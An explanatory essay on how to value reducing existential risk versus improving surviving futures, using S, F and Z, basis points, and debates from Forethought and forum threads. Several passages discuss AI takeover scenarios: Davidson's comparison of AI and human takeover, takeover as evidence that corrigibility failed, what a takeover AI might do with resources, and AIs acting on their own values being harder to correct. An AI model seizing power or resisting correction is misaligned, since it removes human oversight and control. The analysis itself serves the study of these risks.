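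Tom Davidson's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Forethought, 2025) compares an AI that seizes power with a person or small group that uses AI to do so. Davidson leans towards thinking the AI takeover would be less bad. Evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers try to reward AI systems only for good behaviour and can monitor them far more closely. An AI is also less likely to be sadistic or vengeful, and he thinks it would make fewer enormous blunders.

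Davidson recognises that the average AI is a poor guide to one that takes over, because a takeover is evidence that training went wrong. Developers try to give a system good goals and to make it corrigible, meaning willing to let people correct it and shut it down. Davidson thinks a takeover is strong evidence that they failed to make the system corrigible, but only moderate evidence that they failed to give it good goals. The people who would seize power are also unrepresentative, since they are more likely than most to be narcissistic, manipulative or callous.

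Davidson's biggest reservation is about how developers will train later systems. He expects much of that training to be on automatically scored tasks, such as programming, that reward efficiency and steady progress instead of kindness. AIs driven by efficiency and progress might waste large parts of the future, though he would still expect them to create a lot of value by human standards.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalls that several people had already concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation. Even if Davidson is right and an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one, both could lead to futures worth almost nothing.

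We learn little about Z from whether people survive a takeover. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) treats human extinction as a separate question from the loss of the future, and predicts that a takeover that spared humanity would still make the future much less good. Eight billion people on one planet would use a tiny share of the reachable resources. If value depends on how those resources are used, almost all of Z depends on what the AI does with the rest.

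Barnett also objects that slowing AI down might merely postpone an AI-run world. Supporters of delay would have to show that it has a permanent and predictable effect on the far future, which he considers an extraordinarily strong claim. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that someone who thinks only the end of human-originating civilisation has permanent effects should not put AI alignment first, since a civilisation of AIs that humans built would carry on even if every human died. The paper rejects this scepticism about other permanent effects because AI could lock in goals and institutions indefinitely. If it can, the goals of whichever AIs gain control could last too. Barnett's objection therefore weakens the case for delay for its own sake much more than the case for work on what AIs value.

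That work could raise Z directly. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) describes a range of futures in which AI disempowers humanity. An AI that cared somewhat about people might take over without violence, leave them a flourishing sovereign society on Earth and keep only the resources outside the solar system. It might turn those resources into paperclips, simulations in which its enemies are tortured, or an AI civilisation that flourishes on its own terms. Good values in AI systems would also help if a pandemic killed every human but those systems could keep civilisation going.

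MacAskill, who wrote the essay, doubts that companies will train AI systems with such futures in mind, because they will want predictable systems that avoid controversial moral judgments. He also sees a possible conflict with safety, since an AI that acts on its own view of the good may be harder to correct. In the formula, if S is 0.8, F is 0.1 and Z is zero, training that raised Z to 0.02 would add 0.004 to V. If the same training also lowered S to 0.75, there would be no net change in V.

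### When someone else uses the resources

Another civilisation might arise on Earth even after a catastrophe that killed every human and every AI. Mogensen (2023) notes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that an engineered pandemic would be unlikely to wipe out animals distantly related to humans, because pathogens have difficulty crossing between genetically distant species. Earth should remain habitable for hundreds of millions of years, and Forethought thinks it more likely than not that another species would develop a civilisation in that time if *Homo sapiens* were the only species to die out.

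If a pandemic killed all humans, and there were a 60% chance that another species would later build a civilisation worth as much as a surviving human one (0.1), then Z, the value of the future after the pandemic, would be 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. Preventing the pandemic would be worth 0.04 instead of 0.1. Forethought reaches the same total differently. It measures the difference made by all intelligent life from Earth, so a successor species counts as survival, and S, the chance of survival, is higher than people usually suppose. An AI takeover is less likely than such a pandemic to leave room for a successor.

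Aliens might use the resources too. Forethought estimates that there is about an even chance that they would settle this part of the cosmos if no intelligent life from Earth did. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) gives some theoretical support for taking them seriously. It models "grabby" civilisations, which expand quickly and visibly change the space they occupy. New civilisations can't arise inside that space, so any others must appear before the universe fills up, which would explain why humans have appeared so early in its history. In the model, when a grabby civilisation begins, others already hold between a third and a half of the universe on average.

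Forethought works out what this does to F. Let f be the expected value of a surviving future before anyone accounts for aliens, and f* the value of the best feasible future. Let A be the fraction of humanity's potential resources that aliens would be expected to use if life from Earth did not. Forethought assumes that the two civilisations would split contested resources evenly, that both would use them equally well on average, and that value is proportional to resources. Humanity would then displace aliens from A/2 of the resources, and they would have created fA/2 of value there. Subtracting this from both the expected future and the best one gives

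F = (f − fA/2) / (f* − fA/2)

With f at 0.1, f* at 1 and A at 0.5, F falls from 10% to 0.075/0.975, or about 7.7%, because subtracting 0.025 from both values removes a quarter of the value of the expected future but only a fortieth of the value of the best one.

The formula seems to miss half of the effect. It subtracts what humanity takes from aliens but not what aliens take from humanity, which under an even split is also a quarter of the resources. Including both losses gives these values for the same region of space:

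| Outcome | Value from Earth's civilisation | Value from aliens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 0.750 | 0.025 | 0.775 |
| Expected human future | 0.075 | 0.025 | 0.100 |
| Extinction, with no successor from Earth | 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Valueless AI spreads through space | 0 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

If extinction is assigned a value of zero, F is 0.050/0.725, or about 6.9%. Preventing extinction gains 0.050, half of what it would gain if there were no aliens.

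The last row shows the size of the problem that led Forethought to move the zero point. The total after a valueless takeover is 0.025 below the total after extinction, so if zero is set at extinction, the takeover is too far from zero to count as a catastrophe. Moving zero to the takeover means that preventing it counts as work on S again.

Forethought says that aliens still lower F on this new scale, though in the example they do so only indirectly. The expected human future is again worth exactly 10% (0.075/0.750), because the AI would have displaced as many aliens as humans would. But extinction is now worth about 3.3% of the best feasible future, which is enough to count as survival, and including it lowers the average.

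Aliens also change which catastrophes are most worth preventing. In the table, preventing a valueless takeover gains 0.075, 1.5 times the gain from preventing extinction. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* argues more generally for working less on pure extinction risks and more on ensuring that any civilisation that leaves Earth has well-aligned AI. The argument depends on the hypotheses that other civilisations would claim most of the resources anyway and that they would create about as much value with them as ours would.

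For the first hypothesis, *Other civilizations would recover 84% of our cosmic resources* (2025) gives a best guess of 84% and a conservative estimate of 64%. Both figures assume a form of evidential decision theory, which takes into account what a choice indicates about the choices of others, including any exact copies of the chooser elsewhere in the universe. The hypothesis is mostly wrong under causal decision theory, which considers only what a choice causes.

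The difference comes from how each theory weights possible worlds. If only humanity's own effects count, the most is at stake in worlds where humanity is alone and can take everything, and nobody else would use the resources in those worlds. If copies count as well, worlds with more civilisations get extra weight because they can contain more copies. So the 84% depends at least as much on a disputed theory of choice as on evidence about aliens. It would also be too high if resources decayed substantially before others arrived.

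The second hypothesis is even harder to test. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* warns that aliens, uncontrolled AI or the descendants of other animals might make worse use of space than humans would. If any of these filled space with suffering, Z would be negative and preventing extinction would be worth more than F. Surviving humans might also be able to relieve suffering that already exists elsewhere.

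Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the loss of humanity's potential. Convergence Analysis, a research group, accepts the odd consequence that such a catastrophe could in theory happen without being very bad, or bad at all, because other moral agents might do well with what humanity left behind.

### When survival is worse than extinction

With Z in the formula, raising S is good whenever F is greater than Z, even if both are negative. Someone who expects F to be −0.05 should prefer survival to an AI takeover that leads to a future worth −0.2, but should prefer a painless extinction, worth zero, to survival. So for someone pessimistic about the future, whether preventing a catastrophe is good can depend on the catastrophe.

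Mogensen surveys philosophers who think the future may be bad. David Benatar holds that it would be better if there were no more people or other conscious life. Todd May takes seriously the idea that human extinction would be desirable, because people torment so many animals and will probably torment more. The number of victims could be far larger if future societies treat digital minds as tools, much as people now treat livestock. Derek Parfit leaned towards thinking that the future would be worth it, but wrote only that people's descendants *might* make it very good. Mogensen observes that pessimists can agree that humanity has great potential and still expect humanity to waste it.

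F can also be negative if value has an upper limit but no matching lower limit. Many people feel that a free, happy society of a hundred billion people would be nearly as good as possible, which suggests an upper limit. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that badness has no such limit, since a hell ten times as large seems many times worse. Humanity could reach about 10²² star systems. If a good society in one system comes near the upper limit, while each further system of torment adds as much badness as the last, the worst future is more than 10²² times as bad as the best is good. Any chance of that future greater than one in 10²² would then make the expected value of survival negative. The paper presents this as a problem for defending Maxipok on the grounds that value has a low upper limit.

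It is hard to believe that such a tiny probability should settle whether humanity ought to survive. Probabilities that small are impossible to estimate, and a person could avoid the conclusion by also capping how bad a future can be, or by refusing to let very small chances of extreme outcomes decide everything. But the worst futures have an important effect on Z even under much less extreme assumptions. If one AI takeover in a hundred led to a future as bad as the best feasible future is good, that alone would lower Z by 0.01. With S at 0.8 and F at 0.1, preventing those outcomes would be worth as much as raising S by about two percentage points.

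### Where failure ends and poor survival begins

*Discussion Thread*, an online debate in March 2025, was about whether to work on preventing extinction or on improving surviving futures. Peter Wildeford doubted that the two divide as clearly as people think, because much of the risk of global catastrophe does not involve literal extinction. It can also be unclear what counts as extinction. Mogensen imagines a future with no human bodies but billions of digital minds copied from human brains, and asks whether they would count as human.

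A simple example shows how much can depend on where the line falls. Suppose extinction has a 10% chance and a value of 0, AI takeover has a 10% chance and a value of 0.005, and all other futures together have an 80% chance and an average value of 0.1. The expected value is

0.10 × 0 + 0.10 × 0.005 + 0.80 × 0.1 = 0.0805.

| | Takeover counts as catastrophe | Takeover counts as survival |
|---|---|---|
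| S | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| F | 0.1 | about 0.089 |
| Z | 0.0025 | 0 |
| Expected value | 0.0805 | 0.0805 |
| Scale of the problem with F relative to S | 36 | about 92 |

The last row uses Forethought's preferred measure of scale, which treats Z as zero and compares the gain from moving F 1% of the way to 1 with the gain from moving S 1% of the way to 1. Counting takeover as survival makes the problem of poor futures look more than twice as large relative to the problem of survival, although the probability and value of every possible future stay the same.

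Under Forethought's threshold, this takeover counts as survival. If the AI's future were worth 0.0005 instead, S would drop by ten percentage points, but the expected value of the future would fall by only 0.00045. An estimate of S therefore means little without a list of the outcomes that count as failure. Multiplying S from one column by F from the other gives 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, which is too high.

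A project's value does not depend on where the line is drawn. If a project cuts the chance of takeover from 10% to 9% and the other futures gain that percentage point, it adds 0.01 × (0.1 − 0.005) = 0.00095. On the first division, nearly all of the gain comes from raising S to 0.81. On the second, S stays at 0.9 and F rises to 0.0905. A funder with separate budgets for survival and for better futures might pay for the project from either one, depending only on how survival is defined.

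## Measuring an action's effect in basis points of future value

One project can change both the chance of survival and the value of surviving futures, and a funder may want to know how much of the project's value comes from each. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives an exact way to work this out. The results are easiest to compare as basis points (ten-thousandths) of a shared total, though people in the field don't always agree on which total to use.

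### Existential impact and trajectory impact

The paper compares each action with a baseline in which the person wastes the time or money under their control. Let S₀ and F₀ be the survival probability and the value given survival in the baseline, and S₁ and F₁ the same quantities if the person acts. With catastrophe worth zero, the action changes the expected value of the future by

S₁F₁ − S₀F₀ = (S₁ − S₀) × F₀ + S₁ × (F₁ − F₀)

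The first term on the right is the action's existential impact, which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The second is its trajectory impact, which comes from changing how good the future is if no catastrophe occurs. The equation is exact for changes of any size because the two S₁F₀ terms cancel when you multiply out the right-hand side.

The baseline is what would happen without the action, which may be quite different from how things stand today. If a foundation pays for an AI safety laboratory that another funder would have paid for anyway, S₁ is barely higher than S₀, however good the laboratory is. The foundation's effect comes from what the other funder does with the money it saves.

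The expected value of the future can be pictured as the area of a rectangle whose width is the probability of survival, S, and whose height is the value given survival, F. In the baseline, the rectangle is 0.8 wide and 0.1 high, so its area is 0.08. If a reform of how governments oversee AI companies raised S to 0.82 and F to 0.11, the area would grow to 0.0902, an increase of 0.0102.

The added area consists of a strip down the side, a strip along the top and a small corner where the two meet. The side strip is 0.02 wide and 0.1 high, and its area of 0.0020 is the existential impact. The top strip is 0.8 wide and 0.01 high, with an area of 0.0080. The corner is 0.02 by 0.01, with an area of 0.0002. Trajectory impact is the top strip plus the corner, or 0.0082, because the formula multiplies the change in F by the new survival probability instead of the old one. In basis points of the best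 feasible future, the reform has an existential impact of 20 and a trajectory impact of 82, for a total of 102.

The formula changes slightly if the future after a catastrophe has a value other than zero. If Z is that value, existential impact becomes (S₁ − S₀) × (F₀ − Z₀), and the effect of an action that changes Z has a third part, (1 − S₁) × (Z₁ − Z₀). For example, the AI training that raised Z from 0 to 0.02 but lowered S from 0.80 to 0.75 had no net effect, because its existential impact of −50 basis points cancelled the +50 from the third part.

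### The interaction term

The corner of the rectangle is the interaction term, (S₁ − S₀) × (F₁ − F₀). Suppose the reform were split into two separate projects. The first, which only raises S to 0.82, would add 20 basis points by itself, and the second, which only raises F to 0.11, would add 80. Together they would add 102. The extra 2 come from worlds that the first project saves and the second improves.

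*Beyond Existential Risk* assigns the corner to trajectory impact. It is just as accurate to assign it to existential impact:

S₁F₁ − S₀F₀ = (S₁ − S₀) × F₁ + S₀ × (F₁ − F₀)

The reform then has an existential impact of 22 and a trajectory impact of 80. Splitting the corner evenly gives 21 and 81. Any of these versions works as long as both figures come from the same one. Adding the larger figures from different versions gives 22 + 82 = 104, but the reform adds only 102.

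The choice between the two versions hardly matters for most decisions. If an action raises S and F by one basis point each, the interaction term is a ten-thousandth of a basis point. The choice matters more when the changes are very large. Raising S from 0.8 to 0.9 and F from 0.1 to 0.2 would add 1,000 basis points of future value, of which existential impact would make up 100 in the paper's version and 200 in the other.

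One good reason to prefer the paper's version is that it multiplies every change in S by the same F₀, so ranking actions by existential impact is the same as ranking them by their effect on survival probability. The other version can rank them differently. Suppose one project raises S by 2 percentage points and leaves F at 0.1, while a second raises S by 1.9 points and F to 0.11. The paper's version gives them existential impacts of 20 and 19 basis points. The other version gives 20 and 20.9, so the second project ranks higher even though it does less to prevent catastrophe.

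### The world-government case

The reform raises both factors, but an action can raise one and lower the other. In the paper's bioweapons example, a world government removes a 1% risk of extinction but makes civilisation 5% less valuable at all later times, so S rises from 0.99 to 1 and F falls from F₀ to 0.95F₀.

| | Existential impact | Trajectory impact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction term counted in trajectory impact | +0.01F₀ | −0.05F₀ | −0.04F₀ |
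| Interaction term counted in existential impact | +0.0095F₀ | −0.0495F₀ | −0.04F₀ |

The interaction term is negative here, at −0.0005F₀, because the worlds the government saves are 5% less valuable than they would have been. Moving the term from one column to the other doesn't change the total. If F₀ is 0.1, forming the government lowers the value of the future by 40 basis points of the best feasible future. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, describes this as saving the world "in a way that makes it worse".

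The government would be worth forming if it removed a risk of more than 5%. Other risks don't change that threshold if they are independent of bioterrorism and the government doesn't affect them. For example, if humanity has an 80% chance of surviving everything else, both parts shrink by a fifth and the total becomes −0.032F₀.

The word "all" in "all later times" matters much more. If the authoritarian period covered only a tenth of the future's expected value, trajectory impact would be −0.005F₀ and the government would do more good than harm. The break-even point is a fifth. So the case works only if a political arrangement made this century could last through a large part of the future, which, according to the paper, AI could make possible.

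The paper also uses existential impact to turn Maxipok into a claim that could be true or false. The claim is that, in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action that is near-best on overall impact is also close to near-best on existential impact. The paper's illustrative thresholds are 90% of the maximum overall impact and 88% of the maximum existential impact. If a funder must choose between an alignment project that adds 60 basis points, all existential, and a constitutional project that adds 100, of which 10 are existential, the constitutional project is best overall. But it has only a sixth of the largest existential impact available, so the claim is false in this decision.

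A commenter on the forum copy of *Against Maxipok* objected that this version of Maxipok is much stronger than the rule of thumb people accepted, and doubted ever having believed it. The commenter added that proving better actions exist isn't enough to justify dropping a rule of thumb, because people also need practical guidance on finding them. That seems right as a point about advice. But the split is only arithmetic, and someone who keeps Maxipok as a rule of thumb can still use the split to check how much value they would lose by following the rule in a particular case.

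### Three meanings of "basis point"

A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point. Bond traders use it for interest rates, where everyone knows what the percentage is a percentage of. People who write about the long-term future use it for at least three quantities:

- A basis point of survival probability is a rise of 0.0001 in S.
- A basis point of the best feasible future is a rise of 0.0001 in expected value, on the scale where the best feasible future is worth 1.
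- A basis point of today's expected future is a rise of one ten-thousandth of whatever the future is now worth in expectation.

If the chance of survival (S) is 0.8 and the value of surviving futures (F) is 0.1, today's expected future is worth 0.08. Adding 0.0001 to S raises expected value by 0.0001 × 0.1 = 0.00001, which is 0.1 basis points of the best feasible future, or 1.25 basis points of today's expected future (0.00001 / 0.08 = 0.0125%). Adding 0.0001 to F raises expected value by 0.8 × 0.0001 = 0.00008, which is 0.8 basis points of the best feasible future, or 10 basis points of today's expected future.

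| | Basis points of the best feasible future | Basis points of today's expected future |
|---|---|---|
| S rises by 0.0001 | F₀ = 0.1 | 1/S₀ = 1.25 |
| F rises by 0.0001 | S₀ = 0.8 | 1/F₀ = 10 |

If a charity claims a gain of "10 basis points" without saying what they are a share of, the gain in basis points of the best feasible future could therefore be 10 if the charity means that future, 1 if it means survival probability, or 0.8 if it means today's expected future.

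The two units of value always rank one person's options in the same order, since they differ only by a constant factor (12.5 in this example). But when two people disagree about F, whether they assign an improvement the same value depends on the unit. Suppose both put S at 0.8, but one puts F at 0.5 and the other at 0.01. They agree that a basis point of survival is worth 1.25 basis points of today's expected future, but in basis points of the best feasible future, the first values it at 0.5 and the second at 0.01. They also agree that a basis point of F is worth 0.8 basis points of the best feasible future, but in basis points of today's expected future, the first values it at 2 and the second at 100.

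Today's expected future is also inconvenient as a unit because its value changes whenever someone improves it. The reform of AI oversight would raise that value from 0.08 to 0.0902, making a basis point of it about 13% larger. The best feasible future is a better unit for adding up results over several years.

On the other hand, using today's expected future as the unit avoids a problem with later risk. If F leaves out the chance q that civilisation lasts long after 2100, as it does in Forethought's model, then S × F overstates the value of every option by the same factor. If q is 0.5, a basis point of survival is worth 0.05 basis points of the best feasible future instead of 0.1. It is still worth 1.25 basis points of today's expected future, because q cancels from the ratio.

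Many calculations treat a cut in extinction risk as if it raised the expected value of the future by the same percentage. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective* objects that the claim of astronomical value depends on this assumption. Even if a catastrophe left nothing of value, the two percentages would be equal only when S is close to 1, although the difference between 1 and 1.25 basis points is small. The value of what follows a catastrophe matters more. If every catastrophe left a future worth 0.06, perhaps because another species would build a civilisation, the future's expected value today would be 0.092, and a basis point of survival would add only 0.43 basis points of that value.

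Expressing gains as shares of the future's total value removes one large source of disagreement. A longer or richer future increases the gain from reducing risk, which is why the results in Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be* vary so much. But it also increases the total value, so the share changes much less.

### The price of a basis point

In *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off against a 0.01%* (2021), Linch Zhang asked how much a funder should pay to reduce existential risk by one basis point, because the answer would help research groups choose topics. Zhang posted the question on an online forum for effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money and time. Ord estimates the existential risk this century at about one in a million from asteroids and about one in a thousand from climate change. If a basis point is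 worth $100 million, removing the whole asteroid risk is worth $1 million and removing the whole climate risk is worth $1 billion. An asteroid project that costs much more than $1 million would then need a justification besides reducing existential risk.

Zhang gave tentative answers at several prices:

| Cost per basis point | Zhang's view in November 2021 |
|---|---|
| About $100 million | Fund it, if the estimate is resilient |
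| About $300 million | Lean towards funding it if it can't wait |
| About $1 billion | Lean weakly against funding it now, but pay for research and early-stage work |
| Far above $10 billion | Don't fund it |

A resilient estimate is one that further evidence is unlikely to change much, and this condition excludes many estimates. When a reader asked whether $100,000 would be a fair price for a thousandth of a basis point, Zhang agreed in principle but doubted that anyone could robustly estimate such a small effect. The staff time needed to find and check such a project would also be expensive relative to the project.

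Zhang worked backwards from a project that people had gone from rejecting to supporting over a few years, with no important new evidence. Zhang took the project's cost-effectiveness as a rough guide to the threshold for support, then adjusted for probably being more optimistic than grantmakers about both the project and future funding. In September 2022 Zhang added a warning that the estimates were off the cuff, that there were more reasons to raise the price than to lower it, and that other people might rely too heavily on the estimates.

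Other answers in the thread ranged widely. One person's gut estimate was $1 billion per basis point. Another guessed that existential risk over the next century would rise from 10% to 10.13% if effective altruists lost $2 billion of an assumed $50 billion, which works out to about $154 million per basis point. A third started at $100 million but lowered the estimate to about $50 million, because taking $100 million away from existing work in exchange for one basis point seemed a bad trade.

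The highest of these figures came from Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker. In an interview, she had given an estimate equivalent to $200 trillion per world saved. Zhang converted this to $20 billion per basis point and was puzzled by the gap. A reader explained that Cotra's figure was for research into faster responses to new pathogens, and that Open Philanthropy had meant it as a conservative estimate for work that could absorb a great deal of money. Cotra thought work on AI risk was more cost-effective.

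None of these figures is an estimate of what the future is worth. A funder with a fixed budget who cares only about existential risk should pay no more for a basis point than it would cost to get one elsewhere, however valuable the future may be. If basis points cost a steady $100 million each, $50 billion would buy 500 of them, or five percentage points of survival probability. At $20 billion each, it would buy two and a half basis points. The most a funder should pay per basis point therefore rises when more money is available or the cheap opportunities run out.

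### What the price buys

Zhang's question defined an existential catastrophe as an event that would permanently reduce the value of life from Earth to less than 50% of what it could otherwise achieve. A reader pointed out that the future's expected value may well be below half of that potential already, so it wasn't clear what the definition covered. Under this definition, a basis point of risk can also represent very different losses, because avoiding a drop from 0.51 to 0.49 would count as much as avoiding a drop from 1 to 0.

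The same reader suggested pricing extinction first, by asking how much a funder should pay to deflect an asteroid that has a 0.01% chance of hitting Earth and killing everyone, and that nobody else will notice in time. The funder can then ask separately how bad any other catastrophe would be compared with extinction.

Another reply proposed redefining a basis point as one ten-thousandth of the value of moving from a catastrophic future to a near-optimal one, on the grounds that this is what altruists should ultimately want to increase. The price could then apply to work unrelated to existential risk, as long as someone can say what fraction of that move the work is worth. If catastrophe is assigned a value of zero, this unit is almost exactly a basis point of the value of the best feasible future.

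The person who proposed the unit thought it made little practical difference, because they put nearly all the probability on either a catastrophe by 2121 or a future that was very likely to be excellent. Zhang at first agreed that existential risk meant this by definition, but others didn't. One reader thought that keeping humanity "in the game" for another century was valuable, but much less so than securing a wonderful future. Another expected many long-lasting futures that would seem extremely good to people today but achieve less than 1% of what was possible.

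These objections amount to the claim that F could be far below 1. If F is 1, a basis point of survival equals a basis point of the best feasible future. If F is 0.1, a funder who pays $100 million for a basis point of survival is paying $1 billion for a basis point of the best feasible future. The same funder should be willing to pay up to $800 million for a basis point of F, because it does eight times as much good as a basis point of survival. If F were 0.5, that limit would be $160 million.

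### How other risks change the gain

A further comment in the thread showed that the same achievement can add very different numbers of basis points to the chance of survival. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an engineered pandemic will cause extinction in 2030, and no other risk. Preventing the pandemic raises S from 0.99 to 1, a gain of 100 basis points. If there is also a 99% chance that AI will destroy whatever civilisation exists in 2040, the chance of surviving both is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. Preventing the pandemic then raises S only to 0.01, a gain of 1 basis point, because AI destroys civilisation in 2040 in 99 out of every 100 worlds saved from the pandemic.

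In both cases, S rises by the same proportion, about 1%, so preventing the pandemic is worth about 101 basis points of today's expected future. The commenter therefore preferred to measure proportional increases in survival, so that people with very different views about AI could agree on the value of work on pandemics. Zhang found the argument reasonable but had used absolute basis points partly because they were simpler and easier to compare with grantmakers' figures.

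The proportional measure is convenient for choosing among projects that affect the long-term future, but it doesn't show that this future is worth a hundredth as much in the second case. Anyone deciding whether to work on the long-term future at all would need the absolute figure.

The calculation assumes the two risks are independent. Another reader thought the total risk should fall from 100% to 99%. That would be correct if 1% of possible worlds faced only the pandemic and the other 99% faced only AI, because preventing the pandemic would then save that 1%, a gain of 100 basis points. The independence assumption matters much less when total risk is moderate. When S is 0.8, removing a 1% risk gains 81 basis points if it is independent of the others and 100 if it never coincides with them.

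Other risks reduce a project's value even more if the project lowers one kind of risk in every century. Thorstad reworks a study by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who estimated the value of cutting biological risk by 1% without allowing for other ways that humanity might go extinct. When Thorstad includes these, the gain is roughly proportional to 1/r², where r is the total risk per century. If r is 20% instead of 1% and the biological risk is the same, the gain is about 400 times smaller. It shrinks by a factor of 20 because humanity can expect fewer centuries in which the cut could help, and by another factor of 20 because there is less future to save each time it does. If the cut lasted only for this century, the gain would be about 20 times smaller, because only the second factor would apply.

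Thorstad also warns that a "1% cut" can be relative or absolute. A relative cut of 1% lowers a 2% risk to 1.98%, which raises the chance of survival by about 2 basis points if there are no other risks. An absolute cut of one percentage point lowers the same risk to 1%, a gain of 100 basis points.

### The threshold for a grand challenge

Basis points can also set a minimum size for problems that deserve attention. Forethought's 2025 paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* used the term "grand challenges" for developments whose handling significantly affects the value of present and future life. AI takeover was one of its main examples. The paper did not specify how large an effect had to be to count as significant.

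*Beyond Existential Risk* leaves present life out of its definition of a grand challenge and adds a numerical threshold. An event qualifies if the decisions people make around it change the expected value of life that began on Earth by at least 0.1%, or 10 basis points. This is a percentage of the future's current expected value, so with S at 0.8 and F at 0.1, the threshold equals 0.8 basis points of the value of the best feasible future. An event meets it if good decisions would raise S by 8 basis points or F by 1. Taking the 0.1% as a share of the best feasible future's value would make the threshold 12.5 times too high.

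On Ord's figures, climate change would qualify if good decisions could remove all of its existential risk, since that would add 10 basis points to the chance of survival, which is worth 12.5 basis points of today's expected future. Asteroids would fall short by a factor of about 800. Forming the world government would also qualify, because it lowers expected value by about 4%, or 400 basis points.

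People who are pessimistic about F will count more events as grand challenges. If someone estimates S at 0.8, an event that affects only survival must shift S by 8 basis points to qualify, whatever their estimate of F. But an event that affects only F must shift F by 5 basis points if they estimate F at 0.5, and by just 0.1 basis points if they estimate it at 0.01. With a threshold that low, it is hard to see how anyone could tell which events qualify.

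The threshold applies to everything at stake in an event, which is usually far more than one project can affect. If a project captures 1% of the gain available from a challenge that only just meets the threshold, it adds a tenth of a basis point of the future's current expected value. At Zhang's price of $100 million per basis point of survival, that would be worth $8 million.

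## How the lost future gets counted twice

A calculation in basis points is wrong if it counts some of the future's value twice. People make this mistake either by measuring success and failure from different zero points, or by crediting one gain both to work on survival and to work on making surviving futures better. Both errors can happen even when every probability in the calculation is right.

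### Success at +100 and failure at −100

Suppose a good future with advanced AI is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0. Moving one percentage point of probability from extinction to the good future adds 0.01 × (100 − 0) = 1 to the expected value. But an analyst might score success as +100 because humanity gains the whole future, and extinction as −100 because humanity loses it. The same shift then seems to add 0.01 × (100 + 100) = 2. This counts the same 100 units twice, once as a gain relative to extinction and again as a loss relative to success.

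The mistake is harmless if every project under comparison affects only survival, because it doubles all the results and leaves their ranking unchanged. It can change the ranking when those projects are compared with other kinds. If the chance of survival is 80%, a constitutional reform that raises the value of the good future from 100 to 102 adds 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. A safety project that raises the chance of survival by one percentage point adds only 1, but the analyst's scores value it at 2 and so wrongly rank it above the reform.

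A scale that runs from −100 to +100 is fine if the analyst converts every value v with the same formula, 2v − 100. The reformed future's value then becomes 104 instead of 102, which is 4 more than the unreformed future's 100. The reform is therefore worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 and still beats the safety project, which is worth 2.

The gambles that set MacAskill and Moorhouse's scale can also test what score extinction should get. *How hard to achieve is eutopia*, a post about their essay *No Easy Eutopia*, uses a coin flip between a future and extinction. If success is worth 100, an analyst can ask which guaranteed future would be as good as a coin flip between success and extinction. If the answer is a future worth 50, extinction belongs at 0. Scoring extinction at −100 would make the coin flip worth 0, so the analyst should prefer a guaranteed future worth just 1.

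### Measuring from a future without advanced AI

Many people judge AI against a future in which nobody builds advanced AI at all. Call the value of that future N, on the scale where extinction is 0 and the good AI future is 100. Measured from there, success gains 100 − N and extinction loses N. The two always add up to 100:

| N | Gain from success | Loss from extinction | Difference between success and extinction |
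|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 120 | −20 | 120 | 100 |

The last row describes someone who thinks people would be better off without advanced AI even if it went well. In every row, moving one percentage point of probability from extinction to success is worth 1. Someone who puts N at 1 and someone who puts it at 100 therefore agree about what that shift is worth, though the first will describe AI safety as securing an enormous gain and the second as preventing an enormous loss.

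N, the value of a future without AI on a scale where extinction is 0 and success is 100, does matter to the decision whether to build advanced AI. If AI goes well with probability p and causes extinction otherwise, building it is better only if 100p is greater than N. The chance of success must be above 30% if N is 30, and above 90% if N is 90. An analyst who instead scores success as +100, extinction as −100 and a future without AI as 0 will conclude that building it is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above 50%. That threshold is correct only if N is 50, so the analyst has assumed, probably without noticing, that a future without AI would be half as good as a good future with it.

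N is also an expected value. It has to allow for the chance that a civilisation without advanced AI destroys itself some other way.

### When catastrophe should have a negative score

A catastrophe that leaves a future worse than nothing should score below zero. If an AI takeover led to a future of suffering worth −20, moving a percentage point of probability from it to a good future worth 100 would be worth 1.2. Of that, 1 comes from the good future and 0.2 from the suffering avoided. These are separate benefits, so it is right to count both.

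The deaths of people alive now can also justify a negative score for extinction, if the analyst counts them separately. The S × F model leaves out everything before 2100, so F doesn't include the years that eight billion people would lose in an extinction. If those years are worth 3 on the same scale, a percentage point of survival is worth 1.03 instead of 1. The analyst can subtract the 3 from extinction's score or add it to survival's, but doing both would count the same years twice. The pain of a violent extinction is a further harm.

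### A dispute about pausing AI

*Pausing AI is positive expected value*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares building superintelligence by 2034 with waiting until 2100. The author gives building early a 50% chance of going right and waiting a 70% chance, because safety researchers would have decades longer to work. The post measures value from a zero point in which AI never gets beyond human intelligence, and this choice led to an argument.

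Measured from there, superintelligence that goes right is worth $10²⁶, about the combined output of a trillion present-day Earths. If it goes wrong, the value is −$10¹⁸, for a trillion lost future lives at a million dollars each. Waiting costs $10²⁴ because billions more people would die of cancer and old age. The expected value is about $5 × 10²⁵ for 2034 and $7 × 10²⁵ for 2100.

Failure can legitimately have a negative score here because zero represents a future with at least a trillion lives, which a failed superintelligence would destroy. The author notes that this loss is negligible compared with the value of success, which is a hundred million times larger. If the author had instead scored failure as −$10²⁶, equal and opposite to success, waiting would still have won, but its advantage would have roughly doubled, from $1.9 × 10²⁵ to $3.9 × 10²⁵.

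A commenter objected that setting the baseline at zero ignores the chance that civilisation would collapse permanently without superintelligence. The author replied that the trend towards a better world would probably continue until 2100, and that readers could make the baseline negative, though this was unlikely to change the conclusion. Changing the baseline can't affect this comparison, because superintelligence arrives under both options, so the future without it never happens.

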